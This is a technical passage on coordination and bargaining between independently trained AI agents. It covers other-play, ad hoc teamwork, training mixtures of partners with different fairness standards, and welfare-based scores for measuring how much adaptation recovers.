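Ad hoc teamwork trains one agent to join partners it does not control, like a robot joining an existing football team. The agent works out during play what its partners are doing, often by keeping a probability for each type of partner. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes this as learning a best response to a distribution over partners. The goal of zero-shot coordination is instead to find a training rule that several developers can apply independently to produce compatible agents.

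A game from Hu and colleagues' *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows how ad hoc teamwork differs from zero-shot coordination. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each gets its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match one time in nine and average 0.11. An ad hoc agent trained against such partners also has to guess among the nine, because those are the levers its partners pull. Under a good zero-shot rule, both agents pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without first agreeing on names for the levers.

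The choice between ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination depends on what a principal can arrange beforehand. A company whose agent will meet whatever agents other companies deploy faces an ad hoc teamwork problem. Zero-shot coordination requires the companies to use the same training rule, but they do not have to train their agents together or share code.

### Other-play and the ties it leaves

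Other-play is the rule Hu and colleagues proposed. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings of its states, actions and observations that leave its dynamics and rewards unchanged. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies (π₁, π₂) with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, each agent sees its own random relabelling of the game in every training episode. A policy of always pulling the third lever then meets a partner that could be pulling any of the nine, and earns 0.11. The 0.9 lever keeps its identity under every relabelling, so a policy of pulling it earns 0.9.

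Hu and colleagues tested the rule in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The colours of the cards are interchangeable. Self-play agents scored about 24 with their training partners and 2.5 in cross-play. In one mismatch, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.3, and adding a training task about which cards are playable raised it to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.8 points with the best other-play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent.

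Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can have several optimal policies that are incompatible with each other. In their example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds, and both get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. They can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both conventions are optimal under other-play, with an expected total of 0.5. If one player repeats and the other switches, the expected total is −0.5.

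Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking function. Each developer trains several other-play policies, scores them with a randomly initialised neural network that all developers share, and deploys the highest-scoring one. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in their formal version of the problem, but they were not satisfied with it, because developers who share an arbitrary scoring function have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to make unnecessary. They suggested letting developers share only high-level ideas, and no seeds, parameters or code.

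*Expected Return Symmetries* later widened the class of symmetries. Its agents learn transformations of actions and observations that turn one optimal policy into another, even if the transformations change the game itself. With the same base algorithm, other-play scored 21.6 in Hanabi cross-play using 11 learned transformations and 8.6 using all 120 colour permutations. Hu and colleagues did about as well with colour permutations alone, but they used a different base algorithm and the extra task, so the choice of learner matters too. In a cooperative cooking game, the learned transformations raised average cross-play from 6.7 to 15.8, but the agents' self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The method also does not break the tie between repeating and switching.

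Two companies that agreed to use other-play would still write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details such as the network architecture and learning-rate schedule to create 22 implementations, and trained each with eight random seeds. They discarded the 11 implementations whose agents played poorly even with their training partners. In cross-play, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. The small gap is encouraging, but the study covers one game and one base algorithm, and separate companies' implementations would probably differ in more ways than one team's did.

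### Why relabelling does not settle a bargaining problem

In the asymmetric concert game, no relabelling of the concerts or players turns the payoffs for Bach, (4, 1), into those for Stravinsky, (2, 2). Swapping the names of the concerts changes what the players earn by meeting at "Bach", and swapping the players produces a payoff of (1, 4), which does not occur in the game. The only symmetry is the one that changes nothing, so other-play reduces to self-play.

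Self-play needs a single number to maximise, so a utilitarian developer's agents choose Bach and an egalitarian developer's agents choose Stravinsky. Each developer's agents can coordinate perfectly with one another across training runs and still never coordinate with the other developer's agents. Zero-shot methods can therefore reduce the mild losses that Stastny and colleagues saw between agents with the same welfare function, but not the steep losses between agents with different ones.

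Developers may even disagree about what the symmetries are. Once A's payoffs are halved, swapping both the players and the concerts leaves the game unchanged. A developer can therefore count this swap as a symmetry only if they reject comparisons of utility between the players.

### Keeping beliefs over types of partner

Ad hoc teamwork does not require partners to agree on a rule. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that cooks with a partner in a version of the game Overcooked. Its designers recorded a varied population of agents playing the game. They trained a network to compress each agent's behaviour into a few numbers from which it could predict the agent's next actions, then grouped similar behaviours into clusters. In each training episode, the network generated a partner from one cluster, and TALENTS was given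 the cluster and learned to respond to that partner.

After training, the agent no longer knows the cluster and has to infer it. It gives each of K clusters a weight w_c, and after each action by the partner it updates the weights by

w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c · exp(−η ℓ_c) / Z + α/K

where ℓ_c is minus the logarithm of the probability that cluster c gave to the action, η is a learning rate, and Z makes the weights sum to 1 before the last term is added. With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule. A positive α keeps every weight above a minimum, so the agent can change its mind quickly if the partner does.

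In the computing example, suppose A considers only the Nash and egalitarian standards and assumes a standard deviation of 10 hours. B demands 50 hours ten times, then switches to 66.7 after its principal tells it to be egalitarian. A should lower its claim to 33.3 once the egalitarian probability passes one third, which takes ten of the new demands under Bayes' rule and two with α at 0.05.

TALENTS scored higher than two comparison agents on three of four kitchen layouts when playing with partners held out of training. On the fourth, where each player has fixed duties, an agent trained directly against the population did better. When the designers replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version without the α term failed to update and lost reward. In a study with 119 participants, people paired with TALENTS also scored higher as a team than people paired with either comparison agent.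 The designers acknowledge that TALENTS generalises only to partners whose behaviour resembles the training data. The cooks also share one reward, so the agent gives up nothing by following its partner's lead, while a bargainer that does the same can give up some of its own reward.

### A training recipe for bargaining

A developer can adapt these ideas to fairness standards as follows.

1. Generate many bargaining problems that differ in the number of hours, their value to each side, the usable maximum and the outside options. If B could always use 80 hours and always valued them at 0.5, an agent could learn the numbers 50 and 66.7 without learning anything about the standards behind them.
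2. Build partners that follow each standard. For each problem, a partner calculates its share under its standard and bases its demands on that share.
3. Vary how the partners bargain. Some should hold their demand forever and others give way after a few refusals. Their demands should vary by anything from 1 to 10 hours, and some should inflate their opening demand. A few should be greedy and follow no standard, so that the agent does not mistake every high demand for a principle.
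4. Train a policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, on the mixture. The policy sees the problem and the history of offers, but not the label that says which standard the partner follows.
5. Test the policy on new problems, on new combinations of stubbornness and noise, and on standards that were absent from training.

An agent's weights no longer change after deployment, so it needs memory to adapt to a partner based on the history of the negotiation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents with this kind of memory learned to adapt within an episode when they trained against diverse partners. The agents approached a best response to each partner without any built-in assumption about how that partner learned.

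The held-out standards in step 5 should include some that fall between the training standards and some that fall outside their range. An agent trained on Nash and egalitarian partners could meet a B that follows a standard between the two and demands 62 hours. The best claim is then 38. An agent that has only learned to choose between 50 and 33.3 will lose the deal if it claims 50, or 4.7 hours if it claims 33.3. A Kalai–Smorodinsky partner demands 44.4 hours, which is outside the range of the two training standards. The limits of TALENTS suggest that agents will find such partners harder. In this case a claim of 50 would leave only 5.6 hours unused, but if a developer held out the egalitarian standard instead, the agent could lose every deal with egalitarian partners.

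### What the mixture teaches

The share of each standard in the training mixture becomes the agent's prior. If 20% of the training partners are egalitarian, the agent learns to claim 50 hours when it has little evidence about its partner. If half of the partners it meets after deployment are egalitarian, it gets an average of 25 hours with that claim but would get 33.3 by claiming 33.3.

A developer who does not know the real shares of each kind of partner can choose the training mixture by a worst-case criterion. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) compares two of these criteria against a uniform mixture. One picks the mixture that gives the agent the lowest utility, and the other picks the mixture that gives it the highest regret, which is how far it falls short of the best response to each partner. Agents trained with the utility criterion performed best on average, followed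 by those trained with the regret criterion. With a uniform mixture, the agent's worst-case score on one layout stayed close to zero.

In bargaining, the two criteria could easily rank differently. Suppose A has to claim either 33.3 or 50 hours before it learns anything about B, which is either Nash or egalitarian. Under the utility criterion, A should always claim 33.3, which it is guaranteed to get, so it would learn to concede to everyone. Under the regret criterion, A loses 16.7 hours by conceding to a Nash partner and 33.3 by holding out against an egalitarian one, so the hardest mixture has one third egalitarian partners. With that mixture, A is indifferent between the two claims, so even weak evidence about B is useful. This makes the mixture good for teaching A to attend to its partner.

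An automatic search for difficult partners needs limits. *ROTATE* (2025) trains a generator to produce teammates that maximise the agent's regret, but only competent ones, because it might otherwise produce teammates that nobody could work with. Competence is too weak a requirement for bargaining partners. A partner that always demands 80 hours is competent, and the best response to it is to claim 20. If such partners dominate training, the agent learns to give in to extortion. A developer could require most generated partners to follow some impartial standard, and handle the greedy ones separately.

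### Rewarding the agent's own return or joint welfare

Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and the simplest choice is the agent's own return. An agent trained this way learns to hold out against flexible partners and to conform to stubborn ones, since 33.3 hours are better than none.

The agent may also learn to refuse good deals to test whether a partner is stubborn or flexible. Suppose A and B negotiate ten times. A stubborn egalitarian B always claims 66.7 hours. A flexible B starts with the same claim but settles for 50 from the third negotiation on if the first two fail. If A concedes from the start, it gets 333 hours in total from either partner. If A claims 50 and concedes only after three failures, it gets 400 from a flexible B and 233 from a stubborn one. Holding out is better on average if fewer than 40% of the training partners are stubborn. The trained agent would then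 begin every relationship with at least two failed negotiations, even when the partner's egalitarian demand was sincere. Two agents that had both learned to hold out could fail for longer.

The developer could reward joint welfare instead, but would have to choose a welfare function. The choice makes no difference against a stubborn partner. If B insists on 66.7 hours, a claim of 33.3 maximizes the sum of the gains, their product and the smaller gain, as well as A's own return. If B accepts anything, however, A has a real choice and the original disagreement between standards returns, because A learns to claim whatever the chosen function would give it, from 33.3 hours under the egalitarian standard to all 100 under the utilitarian one.

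A developer who trains an agent with flexible partners has to decide how much the agent should take from a partner that would give way. Leaving flexible partners out of training would avoid this decision, but then training would not determine how the agent treats any it meets later.

### Making sure the agent tries every strategy

Even with a good mixture of partners and a good reward, an agent can settle on one strategy too early. If more than a third of its partners are egalitarian, an untrained agent soon finds that claiming 33.3 hours works best on average. It then rarely claims 50 hours, and may never learn to recognise the partners that would accept that claim.

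Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied this problem in a setting much like that of amTFT(W). At each step, the agent chooses one of several ready-made algorithms, called experts, and the expert chooses the action. In bargaining, each expert could be the policy for one fairness standard. The agent learns offline, before it meets its test partners, to choose experts based on information about the situation.

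The usual training method, epsilon-greedy exploration, has the agent choose what looks best most of the time and explore at random otherwise. Here the chance of exploring started at 10% and shrank during training. Pedersen and Crandall's alternative, REGAETune, does the two in separate phases. In the first phase, the agent picks experts at random in every training condition, and a first model learns from the results. In the second, the agent always picks the expert that this model rates highest, and a final model learns from the new data.

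They also varied whether agents received raw inputs, alignment inputs, or both. Raw inputs describe the situation directly, for example through the last actions and rewards. Alignment inputs measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the assumptions behind each expert currently hold.

To evaluate the agents, Pedersen and Crandall defined an adaptability score:

S_comp = (U_d − U_min) / (U_d* − U_min)

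S_coop = (U_c − v) / (U_c* − v)

S_A = min(S_comp, S_coop)

U_d is the agent's average reward with uncooperative partners, U_d* is the best it could expect with them, and U_min is the lowest possible reward. U_c is its average reward with cooperative partners, U_c* is what it would get if everyone cooperated, and v is the reward it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Adaptability is the lower of the two scores, so an agent that does well with only one kind of partner rates poorly. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −3. An agent that always cooperates gets −3 against a partner that always defects, so its competitive score and adaptability are both 0. An agent that always defects has a competitive score of 1 but an adaptability of about 0.03.

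The second game was a stag hunt on a grid, where three hunters together can catch a stag worth 20 points to each, or one can catch a hare worth 10. In the third, the Junior High Game, ten players give, keep or steal tokens to become popular. The average adaptability scores were:

| Exploration | Inputs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Junior High Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | raw | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
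| Epsilon-greedy | alignment | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Epsilon-greedy | both | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Two-phase | raw | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Two-phase | alignment | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Two-phase | both | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Across the three games, two-phase training averaged 0.42, compared with 0.19 for epsilon-greedy training. The choice of inputs mattered much less, with averages of 0.28 for raw inputs, 0.29 for alignment inputs and 0.34 for both together. The choice of learning model also made little difference. A simple nearest-neighbour method with two-phase training and alignment inputs averaged 0.41, and more elaborate neural networks did not do substantially better than the basic one.

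The stag hunt shows why the score has to be calculated for each trained agent before averaging. Of the 90 epsilon-greedy agents, 41 always hunted the hare and 49 always hunted the stag, whoever their partners were. Yet their average scores, 0.38 to 0.47 for competition and 0.58 to 0.66 for cooperation, look like moderate success at both. Two-phase agents did vary their choice, but they hunted the stag less successfully with willing partners, and their cooperative scores were only 0.25 to 0.31. Seven people who played the same game had an adaptability of 0.05, mostly because they kept chasing the stag. However, they had no training and may have been confused by the grid's wraparound edges.

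Pedersen and Crandall caution against applying the results outside expert selection, because random exploration may work well only when there are a few sensible experts to choose from. A bargaining agent with one expert per standard meets that condition. But in their tests agents choose whether to cooperate, whereas a partner with a different fairness standard is willing to cooperate on other terms. A bargaining version of the score could be the agent's lowest score across partners with different standards. An agent that always claimed 50 hours would then score 0 because it fails with egalitarian partners, however well it did with the rest.

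### Partners with conventions of their own

This method assumes that the developer can build partners similar to the real ones. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) consider an agent that must fit into an existing population whose conventions it does not know. Their example is an AI assistant that works alongside human surgeons. An experienced surgeon may prefer to work fast and an inexperienced one cautiously, and each surgeon's preferences are private. In one pairing of an experienced surgeon with an inexperienced one, both get a payoff of 7 if they work cautiously, but payoffs of 4 and 2 if they work fast.

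There is a proof that an agent cannot reliably cooperate with a population if it assumes only that the members are rational and that any two of them reach an outcome close to an efficient equilibrium. Rational here means that over time each member does about as well as it could have done with any single fixed action. Members might identify each other by an arbitrary sequence of opening moves and cooperate less well with anyone who gets it wrong. The number of interactions that an outsider has to observe grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. With ten possible moves and a sequence of six, the lower bound on the agent's losses does not begin to fall until the agent has seen about 10,000 interactions.

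In their solution, the agent first imitates how members of the population behave with each other, just long enough for the partner to reveal what it needs through its play. The agent then commits to a strategy based on the play so far, and relies on the partner being rational enough to respond well. It needs only enough data to imitate the opening phase, not the whole relationship. A bargaining agent could similarly study past deals within an industry and open the way its members do.

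Bandyopadhyay and colleagues judge the agent by its "altruistic regret", the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of what the partner would get in its least favorable efficient equilibrium. This measure avoids having to choose between welfare functions, but it sets only a minimum for the partner's payoff. In the asymmetric concert game, B's worst efficient equilibrium is Bach, which gives B a payoff of 1, so the agent meets that minimum at either concert.

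The commitment phase also depends on the partner adjusting. If A commits to claiming 50 hours, a B that satisfies the rationality assumption eventually claims 50 too, because this gives it a gain of 25 instead of nothing. If B keeps claiming 66.7 on egalitarian principle, it violates that assumption, so the guarantee does not cover it.

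## Measuring how much welfare adaptation recovers

A developer who has trained an adaptive agent needs to know how much of the loss from clashing standards it recovers. This requires a measure of how well a negotiation went, but the obvious measures each favor one of the standards in dispute. Suppose A gives way to an egalitarian B and they divide the computing hours 33.3/66.7. The deal is perfect by the egalitarian standard, but it achieves 89% of the maximum product of the gains (1,111 out of 1,250) and only 67% of their maximum sum. A developer who measured success by the sum would give a low score to an agent that had learned to reach deals with egalitarian partners.

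Garrido-Merchán notes that choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in multi-agent learning means choosing an axiom, not an optimiser. Choosing a measure of success also means choosing an axiom. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* measures success against the Nash solution alone, which suits a tool built to find that solution but would give a lower score to two agents that had agreed on an egalitarian deal. Shedlezki and Agmon compare all four standards, which is fairer but produces four results rather than one.

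### The best score over a set of standards

Stastny and colleagues wanted a single number that would not penalise agents for settling on one defensible standard instead of another. They score a pair of policies π under every welfare function w in a set W and keep the highest result:

score(π) = max over w in W of [ w(π) − w(π_d) ] / [ max w − w(π_d) ]

Here π_d is the outcome when cooperation fails, and max w is the highest value of w that any pair of policies could reach. Each fraction is the share of the possible improvement in w over π_d that the agents achieved. A pair scores 1 if its outcome is the best possible under at least one standard in W.

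In the asymmetric concert game, failure pays both players 0, the highest possible sum is 5, and the highest possible minimum is 2. With the utilitarian and egalitarian standards in W, the scores are:

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 3, 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
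| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The even mixture loses a tenth although it lies on the frontier and is the Nash solution. If W also contained the Nash standard, the mixture would score 1. Adding a standard to W can raise a score but never lower it, so scores based on different sets are not comparable.

The score also depends on the units of utility. If we halve A's payoffs, the mixture gives both players 1.5, which is optimal under both standards, and its score rises to 1 even though the players' behavior hasn't changed. If the players fail to meet in half the rounds, both payoffs and their sum halve, but the Nash product falls to a quarter. Using the square root of the product would make the Nash fraction comparable with the others.

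The order of averaging also affects the result. If half the pairs in an experiment always choose Bach and the other half always choose Stravinsky, their scores average 1. Averaging the payoffs first gives 3 and 1.5, and a score of 0.9. Stastny and colleagues define the score for a pair of policies, so a pair that alternates between the concerts scores 0.9, while the split population still averages 1.

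### Scores with training partners and strangers

Stastny and colleagues trained opponent-shaping LOLA agents and fixed-standard amTFT(w) agents in four games. They compared self-play with cross-play, both between agents with the same welfare function and between agents with different ones. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game have one obvious way to cooperate, while in the repeated concert game and the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, agents can disagree about how to cooperate.

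As the first section described, cross-play scores dropped steeply only when the standards differed. The average payoffs per round in Stastny and colleagues' March 2021 draft show how steeply. These come from 40 training runs of amTFT(w) in the concert game:

| Pairing | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
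| Inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Utilitarian pairs lost about 3% of their total when the agents were trained separately. Pairs with conflicting standards lost all of theirs, regardless of which player held which standard.

The LOLA agents' policies could react only to the previous round. Nearly all their self-play results were close to one of three outcomes: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between the two. On average, A and B got 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play, but only 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play, which used 40 random pairings of agents from different runs. All the efficient outcomes of this game satisfy x + 2y = 6, where x and y are A's and B's payoffs, so (x + 2y)/6 measures efficiency without choosing among the standards. The LOLA agents reached 90% of the frontier in self-play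 and 45% in cross-play.

Clashing agents with fixed standards could in theory score only a little above 0. Stastny and colleagues derive a limit by assuming that each agent follows its part of an equilibrium. Suppose a utilitarian A meets an egalitarian B. A cannot get more than the 2 it would earn in B's preferred equilibrium, because A's part in that equilibrium is already the best response to B. By the same reasoning, B cannot get more than 1. Payoffs of 2 and 1 would score 0.6, so at least one agent has to depart from its equilibrium policy for the pair to score higher.

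Flexible agents did depart from it. In the concert game, pairs using amTFT(W) came close to the frontier whenever their sets shared a standard.

### Recovered share in the bargaining Coin Game

The results for the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game are more informative because agents there can mistake a fair partner for a cheat and punish it. In the table, rows show the first agent's set of fairness standards and columns show the second agent's. An agent with both standards is adaptive.

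| First agent | Second: utilitarian | Second: inequity-averse | Second: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first agent and an inequity-averse second agent scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the second agent was adaptive and to 0.91 when the first was. To judge these gains, we can compare them with what two agents that shared the fixed partner's standard achieved. The recovered share is

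R = (S_adaptive − S_clash) / (S_matched − S_clash)

where S is the score of each pairing. If the second agent adapts to a utilitarian partner, the matched score is 0.82 and R = 0.57/0.70, or 81%. If the first agent adapts to an inequity-averse partner, the matched score is 0.95 and R = 0.79/0.83, or 95%.

The matched score reflects both how well Stastny and colleagues' agents learned the game and how well their standards fit together. It is not a true ceiling, since the utilitarian pair's 0.82 is lower than several other scores in the table. Measured against a perfect score of 1, adaptation recovered 65% and 90% of the loss.

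The pairing of an inequity-averse first agent with a utilitarian second agent scored 0.92 without adaptation. The rules of the game may explain this score if the first agent is the one that benefits more from the Cooperation coins. An inequity-averse standard lets the player who benefits less take some Disagreement coins as compensation. The first agent would allow this, but its utilitarian partner never takes any compensation, so there is nothing to punish. With the standards reversed, the utilitarian first agent punishes its inequity-averse partner for taking compensation. The computing example has a similar asymmetry, because an egalitarian A and a Nash-following B together claim less than 100 hours and still have a deal. The concert game does not, because two players who each defer to the other still go to different concerts.

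This reading could also explain the gap between 81% and 95%. An adaptive first agent can prevent the conflict by recognising its partner's standard and withholding punishment. An adaptive second agent with a utilitarian partner may start by taking compensation, and its partner can punish it before it switches.

Adaptation did not help in every pairing. With a utilitarian second agent, an inequity-averse first agent scored 0.92 and an adaptive one 0.85. The table lists no standard errors, so this difference could be noise. Noise could also affect the recovered share of 81%, which would be 88% if the matched utilitarian score were 0.77 instead of 0.82, and 76% if it were 0.87.

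### Who gained, how long it took and which runs counted

In the concert game, agreements on Bach and Stravinsky both score 1, but A gets twice as much from Bach. In the March 2021 draft's announcement protocol, a flexible B gets a payoff of 1 with a utilitarian A, and a flexible A gets a payoff of 2 with an inequity-averse B. Both deals score 1, though each gives the inflexible agent the outcome it prefers. In the more extreme computing example, a deal that gives A all 100 hours still scores 1 if W includes the utilitarian standard, although B gets no more than it would without a deal.

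The score also combines the quality of an agreement with the time it took to reach. In the earlier example of a flexible A and a fixed B in the concert game, A needed two rounds on average to find B's standard. That delay loses 10% of the possible payoff in a game of 20 rounds and 2% in a game of 100, so the same agent's recovered share could be 90% or 98%. A score of 0.9 could also come from a pair that agreed at once on a slightly wasteful deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that similar total gains in its trading game could come from very different behaviour, with Bayesian agents rejecting many offers and language models accepting most of them.

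The choice of failure point is another source of error. Stastny and colleagues set it at −3 for each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection pays −2 in their draft. If those payoffs still applied, two agents that always defected would score 0.5 instead of 0. This would not affect the comparison of standards in the bargaining games, where failure pays 0.

Some of the results also depend on which training runs Stastny and colleagues kept. They discarded utilitarian agents that learned the egalitarian outcome. A developer could do the same, because the mistake is visible in self-play, but the reported scores then do not show how often training produces the wrong standard. Stastny and colleagues also discarded LOLA runs in the bargaining Coin Game in which neither agent learned to collect coins, and tuned the training settings for the best self-play results. Such tuning can widen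 the gap between self-play and cross-play if the chosen settings favour conventions that only training partners share.

The comparison between LOLA agents in the bargaining Coin Game is the weakest. Most of these agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, so Stastny and colleagues formed a second group by labelling those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian. They acknowledge that the difference was small and that pairing the two groups caused little additional failure. The result therefore tells us little about what happens when standards strongly conflict. The evidence from amTFT(w) is stronger because its designers chose each agent's welfare function before training.

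### A fuller evaluation protocol

A developer can keep the normalised score as a summary, but should report several other things with it.

1. **Each side's payoff, in both roles.** The bargaining Coin Game shows that results can depend on which agent adapts. *Sharing the Road* (2026), in which language models bargain over road space on behalf of an automated and a human-driven vehicle, found the same kind of asymmetry. When only one side aimed for fairness, the two agreed in 84% of trials if it was the automated vehicle and 55% if it was the human-driven one.
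2. **Distance to the frontier.** One measure that doesn't favour a standard asks how far both gains could grow in proportion before they reached the frontier. If A gets 33.3 hours, B gets 50 and 16.7 go unused, both could gain 20% more, so the agents are at 83% of the frontier. Changing the units of either agent's utility does not affect this figure. It should appear separately from any measure of evenness. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a test of language models as buyers and sellers, one model reached the frontier in 21.2% of tasks but struck a deal that was both efficient and fairly even in only 8.5%.
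3. **Agreement rate and delay.** Agreement alone says little about efficiency. When both sides in *Sharing the Road* aimed for fairness, they agreed 99% of the time, but only 73% of trials met the study's efficiency criterion. To account for delay, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports the number of rounds and calculates efficiency both with and without a discount for each round that passes.
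4. **Held-out standards.** Stastny and colleagues tested flexible agents only with partners whose standards were on the agents' lists. A developer should also report results with partners whose standards are absent from both the list and the training mixture.
5. **Stubborn and adaptive baselines.** The stubborn baseline never leaves its own standard, and the adaptive one follows a simple switching rule such as amTFT(W). If a trained agent does no better than the simple rule, its training has added nothing.
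6. **Uncertainty over training runs.** Playing more games with the same agents does not show whether another training run would produce similar ones.

The computing example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose A negotiates ten times with a B that always claims its egalitarian share of 66.7 hours, and ten times with another B that always claims its Nash share of 50. The table compares two fixed policies for A with a rule under which A claims 50 hours at first and 33.3 after two failed negotiations. The set W contains the Nash and egalitarian standards, and every figure is averaged over the two partners.

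| A's policy | Agreement rate | Share of frontier | A's gain | B's gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always claim 50 | 50% | 50% | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| Always claim 33.3 | 100% | 92% | 33.3 | 29.2 | 0.88 |
| Switch after two failures | 90% | 90% | 38.3 | 25.8 | 0.90 |

The policy that always gives way looks best by agreement rate and share of the frontier, but the switching rule has a slightly higher score and gains A 15% more. Without the middle row, a developer might credit the switching rule with the whole improvement from 0.50 to 0.90, when A could have achieved most of it by conceding to everyone. The averages also hide the stubborn policy's complete failure with egalitarian partners, so a developer should report results for each kind of partner too, in the spirit of Pedersen and Crandall's adaptability score.

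Missed agreements can also differ in importance. When agents bargain over computing time, ten failed negotiations over one hour each matter less than one failed negotiation over 100 hours. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a game in which two players silently assign disks of different values to one another, and both lose 20% of a disk's value if they disagree about it. The study therefore measures both how often the players miss an equilibrium and how much payoff they lose.

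In complex negotiations, a developer may be unable to calculate the frontier. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) computes optimal self-interested play exactly in small games and reports standard errors over 50 random games. In larger games, it tests only whether a method improves on what the parties would achieve without negotiating. A developer could calculate the recovered share in small problems and report each side's gain over disagreement in large ones.

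If 40 training runs each produce one agent for A's role and one for B's, there are 1,560 ways to pair agents from different runs, and each run takes part in 78 of them. Because the pairs share runs, treating them as independent would make the error bars too narrow. A developer can avoid this by resampling whole runs and recalculating the recovered share each time. The scores of the clashing, matched and adaptive pairings then vary together, as they should when the same agents appear in more than one of them.

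### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2021 experiments, and later studies cover only parts of this protocol. The closest is *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024), which also has learners use welfare functions to choose their strategies. It examines what happens when both players act as leaders and expect the other to follow. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and one who commits to driving straight gets a reward of 1 if the other swerves. If both commit, each gets −100, a shortfall of 101 that the study calls an arrogance penalty. A similar figure for bargaining would be the difference between what an agent gets in a clash and what it would have got if its partner had given way. For a Nash-following A that meets a stubborn egalitarian B, that difference is 50 hours.

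*The Danger Of Arrogance* also proposes a version of the egalitarian function that does not depend on the units or zero point of either player's reward. Using such a function in W would make the normalised score depend less on units. In asymmetric games, however, using it requires first calculating the best strategy each player could commit to and the other player's best response to that strategy.

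*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the idea behind LOLA to language models and reports 95% confidence intervals over five random seeds. But in its main evaluation, each agent plays 100 games with the partner it trained with, so the intervals don't measure how well it would do with an unfamiliar partner.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) offers a more demanding setting for such a test. It adapts the board game Diplomacy so that players earn points for the welfare of their own countries and can gain by disarming. In one small version, two players border the same neutral province. The paper proves that giving the province to either player leads to an efficient equilibrium, and that each player prefers the equilibrium in which it receives the province. Agents from different developers would have to agree on who gets the province while keeping the peace. An evaluator could record both players'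 points and whether they reached either equilibrium.

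## When both agents adapt at once

A flexible agent has a fixed target if its partner's standard doesn't change. But if both agents are flexible, each may adopt the standard the other has just abandoned. Two such agents are quite likely to meet if separate developers have each made their agents adaptive.

### Swapping standards

Suppose A starts with the Nash solution and B with the egalitarian one. After their claims clash, each infers the other's standard and adopts it. A now claims 33.3 hours and B claims 50, which leaves 16.7 unclaimed. Each agent gets the smaller of the shares that the two standards would give it. If either had kept its original standard while the other switched, it would have received more without reducing the other's share.

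If two agents in repeated play always switch to the standard the other used in the previous round, they swap standards every round and keep returning to their original clash. They alternate between no deal and a wasteful one. On average A gains 16.7 and B 12.5 per round, roughly 40% of what they would get if both used one standard in half the rounds and the other standard in the rest. They do worse in the concert game, where they go to different concerts both before and after each swap and so never earn anything.

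Inferring the partner's current standard more accurately does not solve this problem, because both agents already identify it correctly every time. They fail to predict whether the partner will switch. If A expects B to switch, A should keep its own standard, but if B reasons the same way, neither switches and the clash continues.

### Breaking the cycle by chance

To reach the same standard, one agent has to switch while the other stays. Two identical agents can manage this by acting at random. Suppose each switches with probability p after a clash. A switches alone with probability p(1 − p), and so does B, so the probability that they match in the next round is

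m = 2p(1 − p)

To see what the delay costs, assume that the agents clash in the first round, earn nothing until they match, and then keep the shared standard. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much. If V is the share of the full value that the agents can expect at the time of a clash, then V = δ(m + (1 − m)V). Solving for V gives the lost share:

1 − V = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − m))

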